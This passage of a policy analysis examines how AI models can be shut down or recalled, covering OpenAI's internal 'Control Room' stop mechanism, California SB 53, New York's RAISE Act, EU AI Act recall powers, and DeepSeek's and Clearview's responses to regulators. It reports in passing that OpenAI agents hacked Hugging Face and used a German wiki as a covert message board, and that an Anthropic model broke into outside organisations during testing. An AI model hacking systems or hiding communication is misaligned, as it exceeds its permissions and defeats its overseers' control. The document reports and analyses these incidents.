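3. When the job next asks the model for output, the software running the model checks whether the job still has permission.
4. The software finds the mark and refuses the request.

The delay of up to 35 seconds comes from the third step. The software keeps recent permissions in a temporary store, so a job can continue briefly on a permission that Control Room has already withdrawn. OpenAI wants to make the stop immediate. The system also "fails closed", meaning that the software refuses all requests that depend on Control Room if Control Room breaks down or someone tampers with it. In September, a fault had let the work continue.

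Control Room covers OpenAI's frontier research jobs, so the 35-second figure does not apply to ChatGPT. OpenAI says its public services run on a more centralised system and already have their own takedown and emergency procedures. The company has also published a *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how it assesses and reduces the risks of the models it deploys. A plan for pulling a deployed model needs to settle who can decide to pull it, what evidence is enough, and what happens to customers who depend on it.

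The technical part of revoking a hosted model is the easiest, as OpenAI found with GPT-4o and Anthropic found with Fable 5. But Control Room cannot stop a copy of gpt-oss-120b on someone else's computer, because that computer runs the model without requesting authorization from OpenAI.

### Laws that hold a developer to its own framework

California turned some of these voluntary promises into legal duties with the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025 and which took effect in January 2026. *California SB 53* (State of California, 2025) defines a "frontier model" as a general-purpose model that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. The main duties apply to "large" developers of such models, meaning those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

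A large developer must write, publish and comply with a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must explain how the developer decides whether a model is too dangerous, how it reviews its safeguards before deployment, and how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents. If the developer does not follow its framework, the state's Attorney General can sue for a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

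Suppose a developer writes in its framework that it will withdraw any model found to give expert-level help with biological weapons. If the developer's own tests then show that a model gives such help and the developer keeps selling it, the Attorney General can sue. Without the statute, the developer would only have broken a voluntary promise.

A developer can avoid this duty by never promising to withdraw a model. SB 53 requires the developer to describe its approach to incidents, but that approach does not have to include withdrawal. The developer can also change its framework later, as long as it publishes any material change and a justification within 30 days. The wording seems to allow the developer to make the change before publishing it, although ignoring the old framework before adopting a new one would still be a violation.

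The penalty is also small compared with what a withdrawal might cost. If a hypothetical model earns $5 million a day and the framework calls for withdrawing it for 30 days, the cost of complying, *C*, is $150 million. Even if the Attorney General is certain to win the maximum for one violation, the expected penalty, *pS*, is only $1 million. A developer that looked only at cost would keep the model running unless *V*, the value of everything else it stood to lose, exceeded $149 million. Lawmakers had cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. With the higher maximum, *V* would still have had to exceed $140 million in this example. A court might count each day of delay as a separate violation, which would raise the penalty to $30 million, but the statute does not specify whether it should.

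New York's version is the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final text on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Large developers, defined by the same revenue threshold, will have to publish a framework and comply with it, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains. The state's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. An earlier version set those limits at $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

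The federal government may challenge both laws. In December 2025, President Trump signed a separate executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they consider obstacles to a "minimally burdensome national standard" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it.

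### The "full shutdown" duty that California did not adopt

SB 53 does not allow California to order a developer to withdraw a model, and it does not require developers to be able to shut one down. An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required that ability, but Governor Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

Before training a model covered by the bill, a developer would have had to be able to promptly carry out a "full shutdown", which meant stopping the training, as well as the model and any modified versions running under the developer's control. The developer would also have had to describe in advance the conditions for doing so.

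Because the duty covered only what the developer controlled, a company could have released an open-weight model, shut down every copy on its own servers and complied while strangers went on running the copies they had downloaded. Without that limit, publishing weights would have meant promising to shut down copies the developer could not reach, and few developers could honestly have promised that. The duty would have worked best for hosted models, which their developers can usually switch off anyway.

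A legal requirement to have a working shutdown capability could still have been useful. OpenAI's failed automatic stop in September shows that a company can have a shutdown mechanism that does not work when staff need it. Under such a requirement, that failure might itself have been a violation.

SB 53 is less demanding about incidents too. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the law did not cover OpenAI's hack, and that Wiener considers the narrower law a mistake. The statute's definitions help explain the gap. For example, a developer's loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, so a model breaking into another company's computers without hurting anyone will often not count.

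### Suing over misleading safety claims

Consumer-protection law offers another way to enforce a promise. A company that tells the public it will shut down a dangerous model, with no intention or ability to do so, may be deceiving its customers. SB 53 contains a specialised version of this rule, which prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and about a large developer's compliance with its framework, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith.

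California is now testing a broader claim. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation into the Hugging Face incident in August 2026, served a subpoena on OpenAI on 29 September, and sued the company on 15 November. He alleges that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring (California Attorney General's Office, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). The suit accuses the company of making deceptive safety claims and creating a public nuisance (Scripps News, *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit*, 2026). No ruling on either claim has been reported.

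The deception claim concerns what OpenAI said. A court that upholds such a claim can penalise a company and order it to correct its statements, but the company could often comply by promising less and leaving the model online. This gives developers a reason to write vague frameworks. A developer that sincerely promised to withdraw a model and later changed its mind might not have deceived anyone when it made the promise.

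The nuisance claim comes closer to revocation, because courts can order a defendant to end a public nuisance. If a court found that running a particular model was a nuisance, it might order the developer to stop running it. That would be a large extension of a doctrine best known from cases about pollution and blocked roads. Bonta's suit, however, concerns how OpenAI developed and tested its models.

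### Promises in contracts

A contract can contain a much more precise promise than a public framework. A hospital group could require a developer to suspend a model within an hour of a safety notice and to pay a fixed sum for each hour of delay. A government department could write the same terms into a purchase. If the developer broke them, the customer could sue without having to prove deception or wait for an Attorney General to act. (The EU can make a developer's commitments binding without needing to be its customer.)

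Contracts of this kind protect only the parties to them. The hospital group could make the developer suspend service to the group, but a bank using the same model would be unaffected. The hospital group could also stop using the model on its own, so a suspension clause is mainly useful when the developer knows about a danger that the customer might not notice.

The existing agreements between developers and the US government concern testing. According to EY, the administration announced voluntary agreements on 5 May 2026 under which several leading developers give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation access to models before release. Early access may persuade a developer to delay a model, but agreeing to provide it is not a promise to withdraw one.

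Some contracts make withdrawal harder. Legion LegalTech, the company that sued over the June order, argued that it had a contractual right to use Fable 5. SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a frontier developer and a federal body. If a developer's framework required it to withdraw a model that it had contracted to keep running for a federal agency, it might therefore have no state duty to do so.

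### When the developer is somewhere else

All of these routes are weaker if the developer has no staff or assets in the jurisdiction trying to stop the model. They also differ in what they fail to cover.

| Route | What it can still achieve | What it leaves untouched |
|---|---|---|
| Government request or Seoul commitment | Publicity and diplomatic pressure | The developer's freedom to refuse, and the model |
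| SB 53 | A penalty in a California court | Any assets abroad that could pay it, and the model |
| RAISE Act | A penalty over activity in New York | Activity elsewhere, and the model |
| Suit over deceptive claims | A local judgment against the claims | A developer that made no promise, and the model |
| Contract | Damages, possibly through a foreign court | Everyone outside the contract |

SB 53 applies to more foreign companies than California can effectively punish. The text does not limit the law to developers based in California, and in *California's Landmark AI Law Demands Transparency From Leading AI Developers*, Crowell & Moring expects the state to apply it to any company that sells AI products there. New York's law covers only activity within the state, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026* (2026). Foreign courts usually refuse to collect penalties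 like SB 53's, so a Chinese developer with no American assets could lose in a California court and continue as before. If its revenue were below $500 million, SB 53 would not require it to publish a framework at all.

Damages for breach of contract are easier to collect abroad, but a developer willing to pay them could keep the model running for everyone else.

California's best leverage over a foreign developer is access to the state's large market. SB 53 does not let the Attorney General restrict that access, because the statute's only sanction for violating a framework is a civil penalty.

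## The European Union's power to have a model withdrawn or recalled

Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has allowed the European Commission, the EU's executive, to request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose AI model, and to fine a developer that refuses. SB 53 contains no such power. By early December there was no public sign that the Commission had made such a request. The Commission has strong leverage over American companies with offices and customers in Europe, but very little over developers with neither. It also cannot recover weights that people have already downloaded.

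### From a question to a recall

Under the Act, a general-purpose model can competently do a wide range of tasks, like the models behind chatbots. The "provider" is the company that develops the model and puts it on the market. The AI Office, part of the Commission, supervises these providers. Stricter rules apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning the most capable ones, whose failure or misuse could do large-scale harm in the EU. The Act presumes a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

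A case would normally begin under Article 91, which lets the Commission demand technical documentation and other information. If a provider ignores the first request, the Commission can send another and then impose a fine, as Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* explains. If the documents are not enough, or the Act's panel of independent scientists warns of a systemic risk, the AI Office can evaluate the model under Article 92. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) notes that the Office can appoint outside experts for the evaluation and demand access to the model, including its source code.

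Article 93 contains the power to revoke. According to the official text in the European Commission's *Article 93*, the Commission may request that a provider do any of the following:

- comply with its basic duties, such as keeping documentation and appointing a representative in the EU;
- reduce a systemic risk, if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about one;
- restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it.

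The condition about serious concern applies only to the second item. For a withdrawal or recall, the Commission need only find that the request is "necessary and appropriate", so on a literal reading it could ask for one without evaluating the model. Doing so would be risky, because EU law requires the Commission to act proportionately and a court would want to know why a milder measure would not have been enough. The law firm Wilson Sonsini expects the Commission to use the power only in serious cases.

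The AI Office also prefers to start informally. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes technical discussions with providers as the Office's "first tool of choice", with formal powers kept for cases in which those discussions fail.

### How fines give a "request" its force

A provider can decline a request, but Article 101 allows the Commission to fine a provider that intentionally or negligently fails to carry out a measure requested under Article 93. The maximum fine is 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover in the previous year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million maximum applies to companies with a turnover below €500 million. For Alphabet, Google's parent, Christoph puts 3% at more than €9 billion.

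Cornelißen (2026) points out in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the same maximum applies to giving misleading answers to an information request and to refusing access for an evaluation. Christoph gives a lower figure for these, 1% of turnover or €7.5 million, but that limit comes from Article 99, which deals with giving misleading information to national authorities.

Article 93 allows the Commission to ask a model's provider, and nobody else, to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission cannot switch the model off itself, or order a cloud company or repository to stop supplying it. If the provider refuses, the Commission can fine it, but the model stays online in the meantime. A Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, overstated this power on 11 September 2026 when he told reporters that in extreme cases "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models".

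A provider that refuses therefore keeps its European sales, so whether refusal is profitable depends on how long the withdrawal would last. A hypothetical provider might have a worldwide turnover of €20 billion, including €2 billion from selling one model in the EU. The largest possible fine would be €600 million, equal to about 110 days of those EU sales. If the provider weighed only the fine against the lost sales, it would comply with a two-month suspension but refuse a permanent withdrawal.

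The Commission could respond with a new request and a second fine, but it would have to repeat the procedure. Article 101, as adopted in 2024, has no daily penalty for continued refusal, whereas the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, allows one of up to 5% of average daily turnover. In practice, a large provider also has other products to sell in Europe and other EU regulators to deal with, which adds to *V*, the value of what it could lose by refusing.

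The procedure is also slower than the US order against Anthropic, which exposed the company to possible prosecution from the evening the Commerce Department's letter arrived. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and let it reply. The provider can then challenge the fine in the EU's courts, which may cancel, reduce or increase it. A provider that resisted could probably keep its model on sale for many months.

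### Turning a provider's offer into an obligation

Article 93 also lets the AI Office open a "structured dialogue" with the provider before requesting a measure. If the provider of a model with systemic risk then offers commitments that would reduce the risk, the Commission can make them binding by a formal decision and declare that it has no further grounds for action.

Suppose a developer offers to suspend a model in the EU within 24 hours if the developer's tests find that the model can escape from a secured computer system. The developer could later weaken that promise under SB 53, but could not change it on its own once the Commission had made it binding.

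Christoph compares this with EU competition law, where companies often end an investigation by offering to change their behaviour. In 2013 the Commission fined Microsoft €561 million for breaking its commitment to offer users a choice of web browsers. The AI Act is less clear about the consequences of breaking a commitment. Article 101 requires the Commission to take commitments into account when it sets a fine, but its list of punishable failures does not include breaking one. The Commission would probably have to treat the breach as an infringement of the provider's underlying duties, or request the same measure under Article 93 and fine the provider if it refused.

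A binding commitment may be more useful for revocation than a recall request, because the Commission and the provider can agree on the trigger, the deadline and the evidence before an emergency. The Commission has not announced any such commitments.

### What recalling a model could mean

Article 93 uses "withdraw" and "recall" for models, but the Act defines them only for AI systems, which are finished products such as chatbots. Under Article 3, withdrawal is any measure that aims to prevent a system in the supply chain from being made available on the market. Once a provider has made a system available to "deployers", recall is any measure that aims to return it to the provider, take it out of service or disable its use. The drafters adapted both terms from product safety law, which covers goods such as toasters.

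The definitions suit a hosted model well enough, because the provider can stop serving customers in the EU. The request would concern only the EU market, so users elsewhere could continue to use the model. A provider can estimate where its customers are from their IP and billing addresses. This is easier than checking their nationality, which the US order required Anthropic to do. Some users would get round the block by disguising their location.

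Withdrawal and recall are much harder to apply to an open-weight model. OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b on 5 August 2025, three days after the Act's duties for new general-purpose models began to apply. If the Commission requested its withdrawal, OpenAI could remove the files from its Hugging Face page or block downloads from the EU. If the Commission requested a recall, OpenAI could not itself achieve any of the three aims in the definition, because they all depend on the people who hold copies.

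The phrase "any measure aiming to" may protect the provider, because it suggests that a recall is only a duty to try. OpenAI might meet that duty by warning known users, ending the model licence and asking repositories to delete copies. Article 101 supports this reading, because a company that has done everything possible has not failed intentionally or negligently. Under this reading, a provider could lawfully complete a recall while thousands of people continued to run the model.

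Under a literal reading, taking a copy back from a hobbyist would also not count as a recall, because the Act's definition of a deployer excludes people who use a system for personal, non-professional purposes. The Commission could argue that the definitions should apply loosely to models because they were written for something else, but no court has had to decide the question.

The Commission cannot yet act against some older models. Wilson Sonsini notes that providers that put a model on the market before 2 August 2025 generally have until 2 August 2027 to make it comply. This includes DeepSeek's R1, which was released in January 2025.

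### Providers based outside the EU

The Act covers any provider that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever it is based. A provider places a model on the market when it first supplies the model there for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity, even free of charge. The recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the start of the Act, list direct downloads and programming interfaces among the ways to do this. The Act therefore probably covers a company in Hangzhou that, as part of its business, posts weights online for Europeans to download.

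Under Article 54, a non-EU provider must appoint an authorised representative in the EU before it places a model on the market. The representative checks that the provider has drawn up the technical documentation, keeps a copy for ten years, and answers the AI Office's questions. If it believes the provider is breaking the Act, it must end the arrangement and tell the AI Office why. Slaughter and May's *The EU AI Act* (2026) warns companies that the role involves more than receiving correspondence.

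A representative partly solves the problem of investigating a provider abroad, because EU officials can demand the representative's copy of the documents inside the EU. But the representative does not hold the provider's weights and cannot switch the model off.

Many open-source providers do not need an authorised representative. Article 54 exempts them if the model's licence lets people use, change and share it, and its weights and basic technical details are public. They must still publish a summary of their training data and have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk, because the Commission is most likely to want those withdrawn.

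A capable model can still fall under the exemption. Slaughter and May give the example of distillation, in which one model learns from another. Under the Commission's guidelines, the computing used to train the original model does not count towards the new model's total. An open-weight model made this way might therefore stay below 10²⁵ operations while being good enough at hacking to worry the Commission. The Commission can still designate such a model as a systemic risk, but until then the Commission may have nobody in the EU to send a request to.

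### A provider with nothing in Europe

A Commission fine is enforceable in the EU's member states under Article 299 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, so officials can seize a company's bank accounts and property there. A provider without an office in the EU may still have customers there, and officials can also seize the money those customers owe it. How much the Commission can achieve depends on the provider's assets in the EU.

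| What the provider has in the EU | What the Commission can use | What stays out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Offices and bank accounts | A fine it can collect | The model itself, if the provider accepts the fine |
| Paying customers only | Money those customers owe, and the provider's wish to keep them | Assets elsewhere |
| A representative only | Documents, and someone who must answer questions | Money to pay a fine |
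| Nothing | Publicity, and pressure on European users | The provider and its model |

In the last case, the Commission can still send the provider a request and fine it for refusing. It can also fine the provider for failing to appoint a representative, if one was required. Foreign courts would very likely refuse to enforce either fine, and the provider has no European business to lose, so it has no financial reason to obey. DeepSeek has already defied Italy's data protection regulator.

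The Commission would then have to find someone else to act. A European company that retrains a downloaded model heavily enough can become the provider of the new version, and the Commission can send that company a request. EU law also gives authorities wider powers over AI systems than over models. If a product poses a serious risk and nothing else works, the EU's 2019 regulation on market surveillance lets authorities require online services to restrict access to a website. This power might be enough to block a foreign developer's chatbot in Europe, but it is much less clear that it covers weights in a repository, because a model on its own is not an AI system.

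Chinese developers differ in how much they would lose by defying the Commission. 虎嗅网's *欧盟的“有条件需要* (2026), from a Chinese business news site, reports that the German engineering company Siemens has expanded its work with Alibaba's cloud business and built Alibaba's Qwen models into its software. Alibaba would put that business at risk, while a laboratory that mainly gives away weights has much less to lose.

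### The first four months of enforcement

Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Mätzler, whose firm acts as a representative for providers, says the requests show that the office now expects companies to have their documents ready and a representative in place.

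Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, told Euractiv that the questions covered how developers protect models from theft, what access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor use after release. The Commission also asked more than 30 companies about copyright. It did not write to every provider, because it was already talking closely with some. Foo had reported on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic were among those in talks, in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

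Most of the attention soon went to those two companies. OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model had broken into three outside organisations during testing. In September OpenAI confirmed that its agents had also used a German-language wiki as a message board. Regnier made the remark about recalls a few days later. By 9 October the Commission had demanded information from both companies, according to dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both had already handed over documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office considered these insufficient.

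In November the Commission also asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed as a result (Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or in January. A spokesperson replied that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers (Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

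These cases are awkward for a first use of Article 93. The Act generally exempts research and testing before a model's release, and the break-ins happened during tests. Bloomberg's sources thought the break-ins could still count as failures of risk assessment, but lawyers have questioned whether the Act covers them. Even if it does, the Commission cannot have a model withdrawn from the European market if the provider never put it there. The Commission would have to show that a related model already on sale carries the same danger.

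The AI Office has few people to do this work. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). In late September the New York Times counted about 40 people in the AI safety unit, as quoted in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). Christoph cites a report by the advocacy group Pour Demain that recommends at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

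No formal action against a Chinese provider had been reported by early December. However, Virkkunen said that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world but did not name them, so a Chinese company may have received one. 虎嗅网 reports that no Chinese model developer was among the roughly 190 organisations that had signed the EU's voluntary code on labelling AI-generated content by August. That code is separate from the one on the safety of general-purpose models.

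Meta is the best-known company that declined to sign the safety code. Declining is lawful, but the Commission says in its guidelines that non-signatories should expect more requests for information. Meta did not immediately answer when Euractiv asked whether it had received one in August, and the Commission has not announced any case against it.

### Whether the threat already works

There is some evidence that the Act affects what companies do. OpenAI filed an incident report about the wiki with the Commission, as Regnier confirmed in The Star's *EU probing OpenAI agents' takeover of German site* (2026). Most providers of the most advanced models have signed the safety code. Anthropic now adds a hidden watermark to text from its models worldwide and has explicitly linked this to the Act.

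These measures cost a company much less than losing a product would. The watermark responds to the Act's transparency rules, which do not concern recalls, and Slaughter and May suspect that Anthropic applied it globally partly because running a separate European version would take too much computing power. The incident report may not have been prompt. Regnier would not say when it arrived, and Cornelißen cites reporting that OpenAI's leaders had known about the wiki for weeks before the company confirmed it publicly. The evidence supports only the claim that American companies will give the Commission paperwork and make changes they can afford.

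Nobody knows whether a developer would withdraw a profitable model at the Commission's request, and the nearest precedent suggests it could take a long time to find out. Under the Digital Services Act, the Commission opened proceedings against the social network X in December 2023 and fined it two years later. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament from the same party as the Commission's president, has already complained that enforcement of the AI Act is "not on the level" he would like. In November a group of civil-society organisations, researchers and MEPs urged EU leaders to back every available step, up to removing models from the market.

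The Commission has its own reasons to hesitate. Since the Fable 5 shutdown, some European companies have moved work to Chinese models they can run themselves. If the Commission had an American model withdrawn, European companies that had built it into their products would lose it, and more of them might switch to downloaded weights, which the Commission could not recall. Cornelißen considers a recall unlikely but no longer unthinkable, and advises software developers to make sure they can change models quickly.

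## DeepSeek and Clearview: developers that rejected a foreign regulator's authority

DeepSeek told Italy's data protection authority in January 2025 that European law did not apply to it. Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company, has made much the same claim in response to nearly €100 million in European fines. DeepSeek's case is more informative because the company accepted the authority of South Korea's regulator within weeks of rejecting Italy's.

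### Italy's order against DeepSeek

DeepSeek became famous in January 2025 with its R1 model, which it offered as a free chatbot and as weights for download. On 28 January, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, asked the two companies behind the chatbot what personal data they collected, on what legal basis, and whether they stored it in China.

The companies replied the next day. According to the order that followed, the Garante's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025), they said that they had not entered the Italian market and did not plan to, that they had removed the app from Italian app stores, and that the GDPR did not apply to their use of personal data.

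The Garante confirmed that the app was gone from Apple's and Google's stores, but found that the website still worked and that people who had already registered could still log in. DeepSeek was limiting new registrations, but said this was because of large-scale attacks on its service. The Garante concluded that DeepSeek was offering its service to people in Italy and that the GDPR therefore applied.

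On 30 January the Garante ordered both companies to immediately stop processing the data of people in Italy. A chatbot cannot answer people without processing what they type, so this amounted to a ban on the service. The breaches the Garante listed included a privacy policy available only in English, storage in China without proper safeguards, and no representative in the EU. In its press release, *Intelligenza artificiale* (2025), it called the companies' reply "entirely unsatisfactory". Ignoring the order can lead to a criminal penalty under Italian law as well as a GDPR fine.

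DeepSeek had withdrawn its app before the Garante issued its order, so the order added only a ban on the website and existing accounts. DeepSeek alone could carry out that ban, on its own servers. *DeepSeek One Year Later* (Christakis and Raj, 2026) reports that the ban was still in force a year later and records no fine for breaking it.

### How South Korea got a different answer

DeepSeek launched in South Korea on 15 January 2025. The country's privacy regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC), had to send its first questions by email because the company had no representative there. The PIPC found that DeepSeek was passing users' prompts to other companies, including Beijing Volcano Engine Technology, without telling users or asking for their consent.

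DeepSeek admitted to the PIPC that it had not taken Korean law into account when it launched worldwide. On 15 February it removed its app from Korean stores at the regulator's recommendation. This withdrawal was fairly mild, since people who already had the app could keep using it.

According to Christakis and Raj's account of the next ten weeks, DeepSeek appointed a Korean representative by late February. On 17 March it gave users a way to keep their prompts out of training, and on 28 March it submitted a privacy policy in Korean. It also introduced an age check, and on 10 April it stopped sending new prompts to Volcano Engine. The PIPC published its findings on 24 April and told the company to delete the data it had already passed on. Four days later DeepSeek reported that it had complied, and downloads resumed the same day. Because DeepSeek accepted the PIPC's recommendations, they gained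 the force of binding orders. The PIPC plans to inspect the company at least twice a year.

### Testing three explanations

Christakis and Raj attribute the difference to enforcement leverage, accountability structures, and market incentives. All three explanations are plausible, but the study's evidence fits some better than others.

The leverage they describe is the PIPC's record of tough enforcement. It had ordered Kakao Pay, a Korean payments company, to destroy AI models trained on unlawfully obtained data. DeepSeek may well have noticed. But Kakao Pay is in South Korea, where the PIPC can enforce its orders. It can't enforce them in China, where DeepSeek keeps its models. The Garante also had a reputation for tough enforcement. It had banned ChatGPT in 2023 and fined OpenAI €15 million in December 2024, a month before it wrote to DeepSeek. A difference in reputation can't explain much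 unless DeepSeek knew the Korean record and ignored the Italian one.

The argument about accountability concerns local representatives. South Korea requires a foreign company with a business unit in the country to name that unit as its representative, whereas the GDPR lets a company hire an outside firm. A regulator can reach a local unit's staff and money. The timing weakens this argument, however, because South Korea strengthened the rule in April 2025, after DeepSeek had suspended downloads, appointed a representative and made most of its changes.

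DeepSeek had denied being subject to EU law, but it quickly obeyed an EU regulator when the order was specific and easy to carry out. On 21 May 2025 the Greek data protection authority ordered the company to appoint an EU representative, a contact for regulators much like the one the AI Act requires. DeepSeek named a Vienna firm, Prighter, within a week.

The third reason is that South Korea may have mattered more to DeepSeek than any single European country. Christakis and Raj think this may be the most important of the three, and it fits the company's statement that it had no plans for Italy. But they give no figures for DeepSeek's users or income in either country. Without those figures, the argument is close to circular, since the main evidence that DeepSeek valued the Korean market is that it cooperated there.

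The contrast may also be slightly overstated. DeepSeek added a section on European users' rights to its privacy policy on 14 February 2025, the day before it suspended downloads in South Korea. The study says European users still lack the opt-out from training that Korean users have, but in a separate article, *DeepSeek and the China data question*, Christakis quotes the current policy as giving them one. A lack of staff might explain some of the remaining difference, since DeepSeek reportedly had fewer than 200 employees when more than a dozen regulators began asking it questions.

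### Applying the compliance condition to both countries

The chance of collecting a fine, *p* in the condition *pS* + *V* > *C*, was probably low in both countries because DeepSeek appears to have had no local assets when the inquiries began. The two regulators differed more in what they asked for.

The PIPC gave DeepSeek a list of changes to make and a way to return to the app stores. DeepSeek could keep its Korean business by obeying, so that business counted towards *V*. The Garante ordered DeepSeek to stop serving people in Italy. Obeying meant losing the Italian business, so that business counted towards *C*.

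Suppose, using invented figures, that the chatbot is worth €3 million to DeepSeek in each country, the changes the PIPC wants cost €1 million, and the expected fine is €100,000 in both places. If South Korea can keep DeepSeek out of its market, defying the PIPC costs €3.1 million and complying costs €1 million, so DeepSeek complies. In Italy, complying costs the full €3 million. If the authorities there cannot shut off the website, defying them costs only the expected €100,000 fine, so DeepSeek ignores the order. DeepSeek behaves differently in the two countries even though the markets are equally valuable and the fines are identical.

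DeepSeek might have been able to get the Italian ban lifted. The Garante had lifted its ban on ChatGPT within weeks, after OpenAI changed its privacy notices and let people opt out of training. But one of DeepSeek's breaches was storing data in China, and fixing that might have meant paying for servers elsewhere. The PIPC, by contrast, objected to particular transfers, which DeepSeek could stop without moving its whole service. According to Christakis, the company has still not offered to store Europeans' data outside China.

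This account suggests that South Korea's success is easier to repeat than the study implies. A regulator that is unlikely to collect a fine can still get a foreign developer to make changes if they cost less than the market is worth and the developer believes that making them will end the matter. The same approach is of little use to a regulator that wants the model permanently withdrawn, because it has nothing to offer the developer in return.

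### Berlin's notice to Apple and Google

On 6 May 2025, Berlin's data protection commissioner asked DeepSeek to bring its data handling into line with the GDPR, stop sending data to China, or voluntarily remove its apps from the German app stores. DeepSeek did none of these. On 27 June, the commissioner sent Apple and Google notices describing the app as illegal content and asking them to decide whether to block it in Germany.

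The notices relied on Article 16 of the Digital Services Act, which lets anyone report illegal content to an online service. The commissioner coordinated with three other German states and informed the federal agency that oversees the Act. Christakis and Raj see the notices as a creative attempt to use the platforms after direct enforcement had failed. The commissioner would have had to enforce an order or a fine against a company in Hangzhou, whereas the companies that own the two app stores have offices, staff and customers in Germany.

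Apple and Google declined to remove the app from their German stores. The Berlin regulator had sent them a notice, not an order, so the decision was left to the companies and they faced no fine for keeping the app. In the condition's terms, *p* was high and *S* was close to zero.

The legal argument in the notices was also open to doubt. Berlin mainly argued that DeepSeek transferred personal data to China without the safeguards the GDPR requires for transfers. Christakis argues that the transfer rules do not apply when a foreign company collects data directly from users, as DeepSeek does, and guidelines from the EU's board of privacy regulators give a nearly identical example. DeepSeek would still have to meet the GDPR's other requirements, such as those on security and transparency, which the Garante had relied on. Berlin was asking two American companies to settle a disputed point of European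 law against DeepSeek, for one country, so it is not very surprising that they did not remove the app.

### Why none of this touched the weights

DeepSeek published R1 under the MIT licence, an open-source licence that lets anyone use, change and share the model. An Italian company can download the weights and run them on its own computers, so DeepSeek never receives or processes its staff's questions.

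The Garante's order would not apply to that company, because the order prohibits two Chinese firms from processing Italians' data. The Korean suspension and the Berlin notices concerned an app. In all three countries, regulators were enforcing privacy law against a service, which does not include copies of the weights on other people's computers. India's government publicly distinguished between the service and the model. In January 2025, its finance ministry told staff to avoid tools such as ChatGPT and DeepSeek on office computers. Around the same time, its technology minister suggested hosting DeepSeek's model on Indian servers so that Indians could use it safely.

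Running the model locally solves the privacy problem but leaves other dangers. In 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested DeepSeek's downloadable weights with 17 known jailbreaking techniques. Christakis reports that the models complied with 94–100% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 5–12% for the American models in the test. A regulator worried about such misuse would need to restrict the weights themselves, which a privacy order doesn't allow it to do.

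Downloads of DeepSeek's models from Hugging Face rose by 960% in the nine months after R1 came out, according to the same US centre. Christakis and Raj treat this as a sign that the regulators had no visible effect on the company's worldwide growth. The figure is weaker evidence about the orders themselves, because no regulator had tried to restrict those downloads.

Microsoft researchers estimated the DeepSeek chatbot's market share at 89% in China, 56% in Belarus and 43% in Russia, and found low use in Europe and North America. The study partly attributes the low Western use to regulators. That may be right, but people there could already choose among several American chatbots, and the estimates don't show how much each factor contributed.

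### Clearview's unpaid fines

Clearview AI has conceded much less than DeepSeek, which at least changed its privacy policy and appointed a representative. The New York company collected billions of photographs of faces from the open web and sells police forces a tool for searching them. Five European regulators found that this broke data protection law, fined the company and told it to stop.

| Regulator | Announced | Fine |
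|---|---|---|
| Italy | March 2022 | €20m |
| United Kingdom | May 2022 | £7.5m |
| Greece | July 2022 | €20m |
| France | October 2022 | €20m, plus €5.2m in 2023 for not complying |
| Netherlands | September 2024 | €30.5m, with up to €5.1m more for continuing |

Clearview's EU fines total €95.7 million, excluding the conditional Dutch penalty. By late 2025 no regulator had reported collecting any of the money. When the Dutch authority announced its fine, Clearview's chief legal officer, Jack Mulcaire, replied that the company had no place of business or customers in the EU, that the GDPR did not apply to it, and that the decision was "unenforceable".

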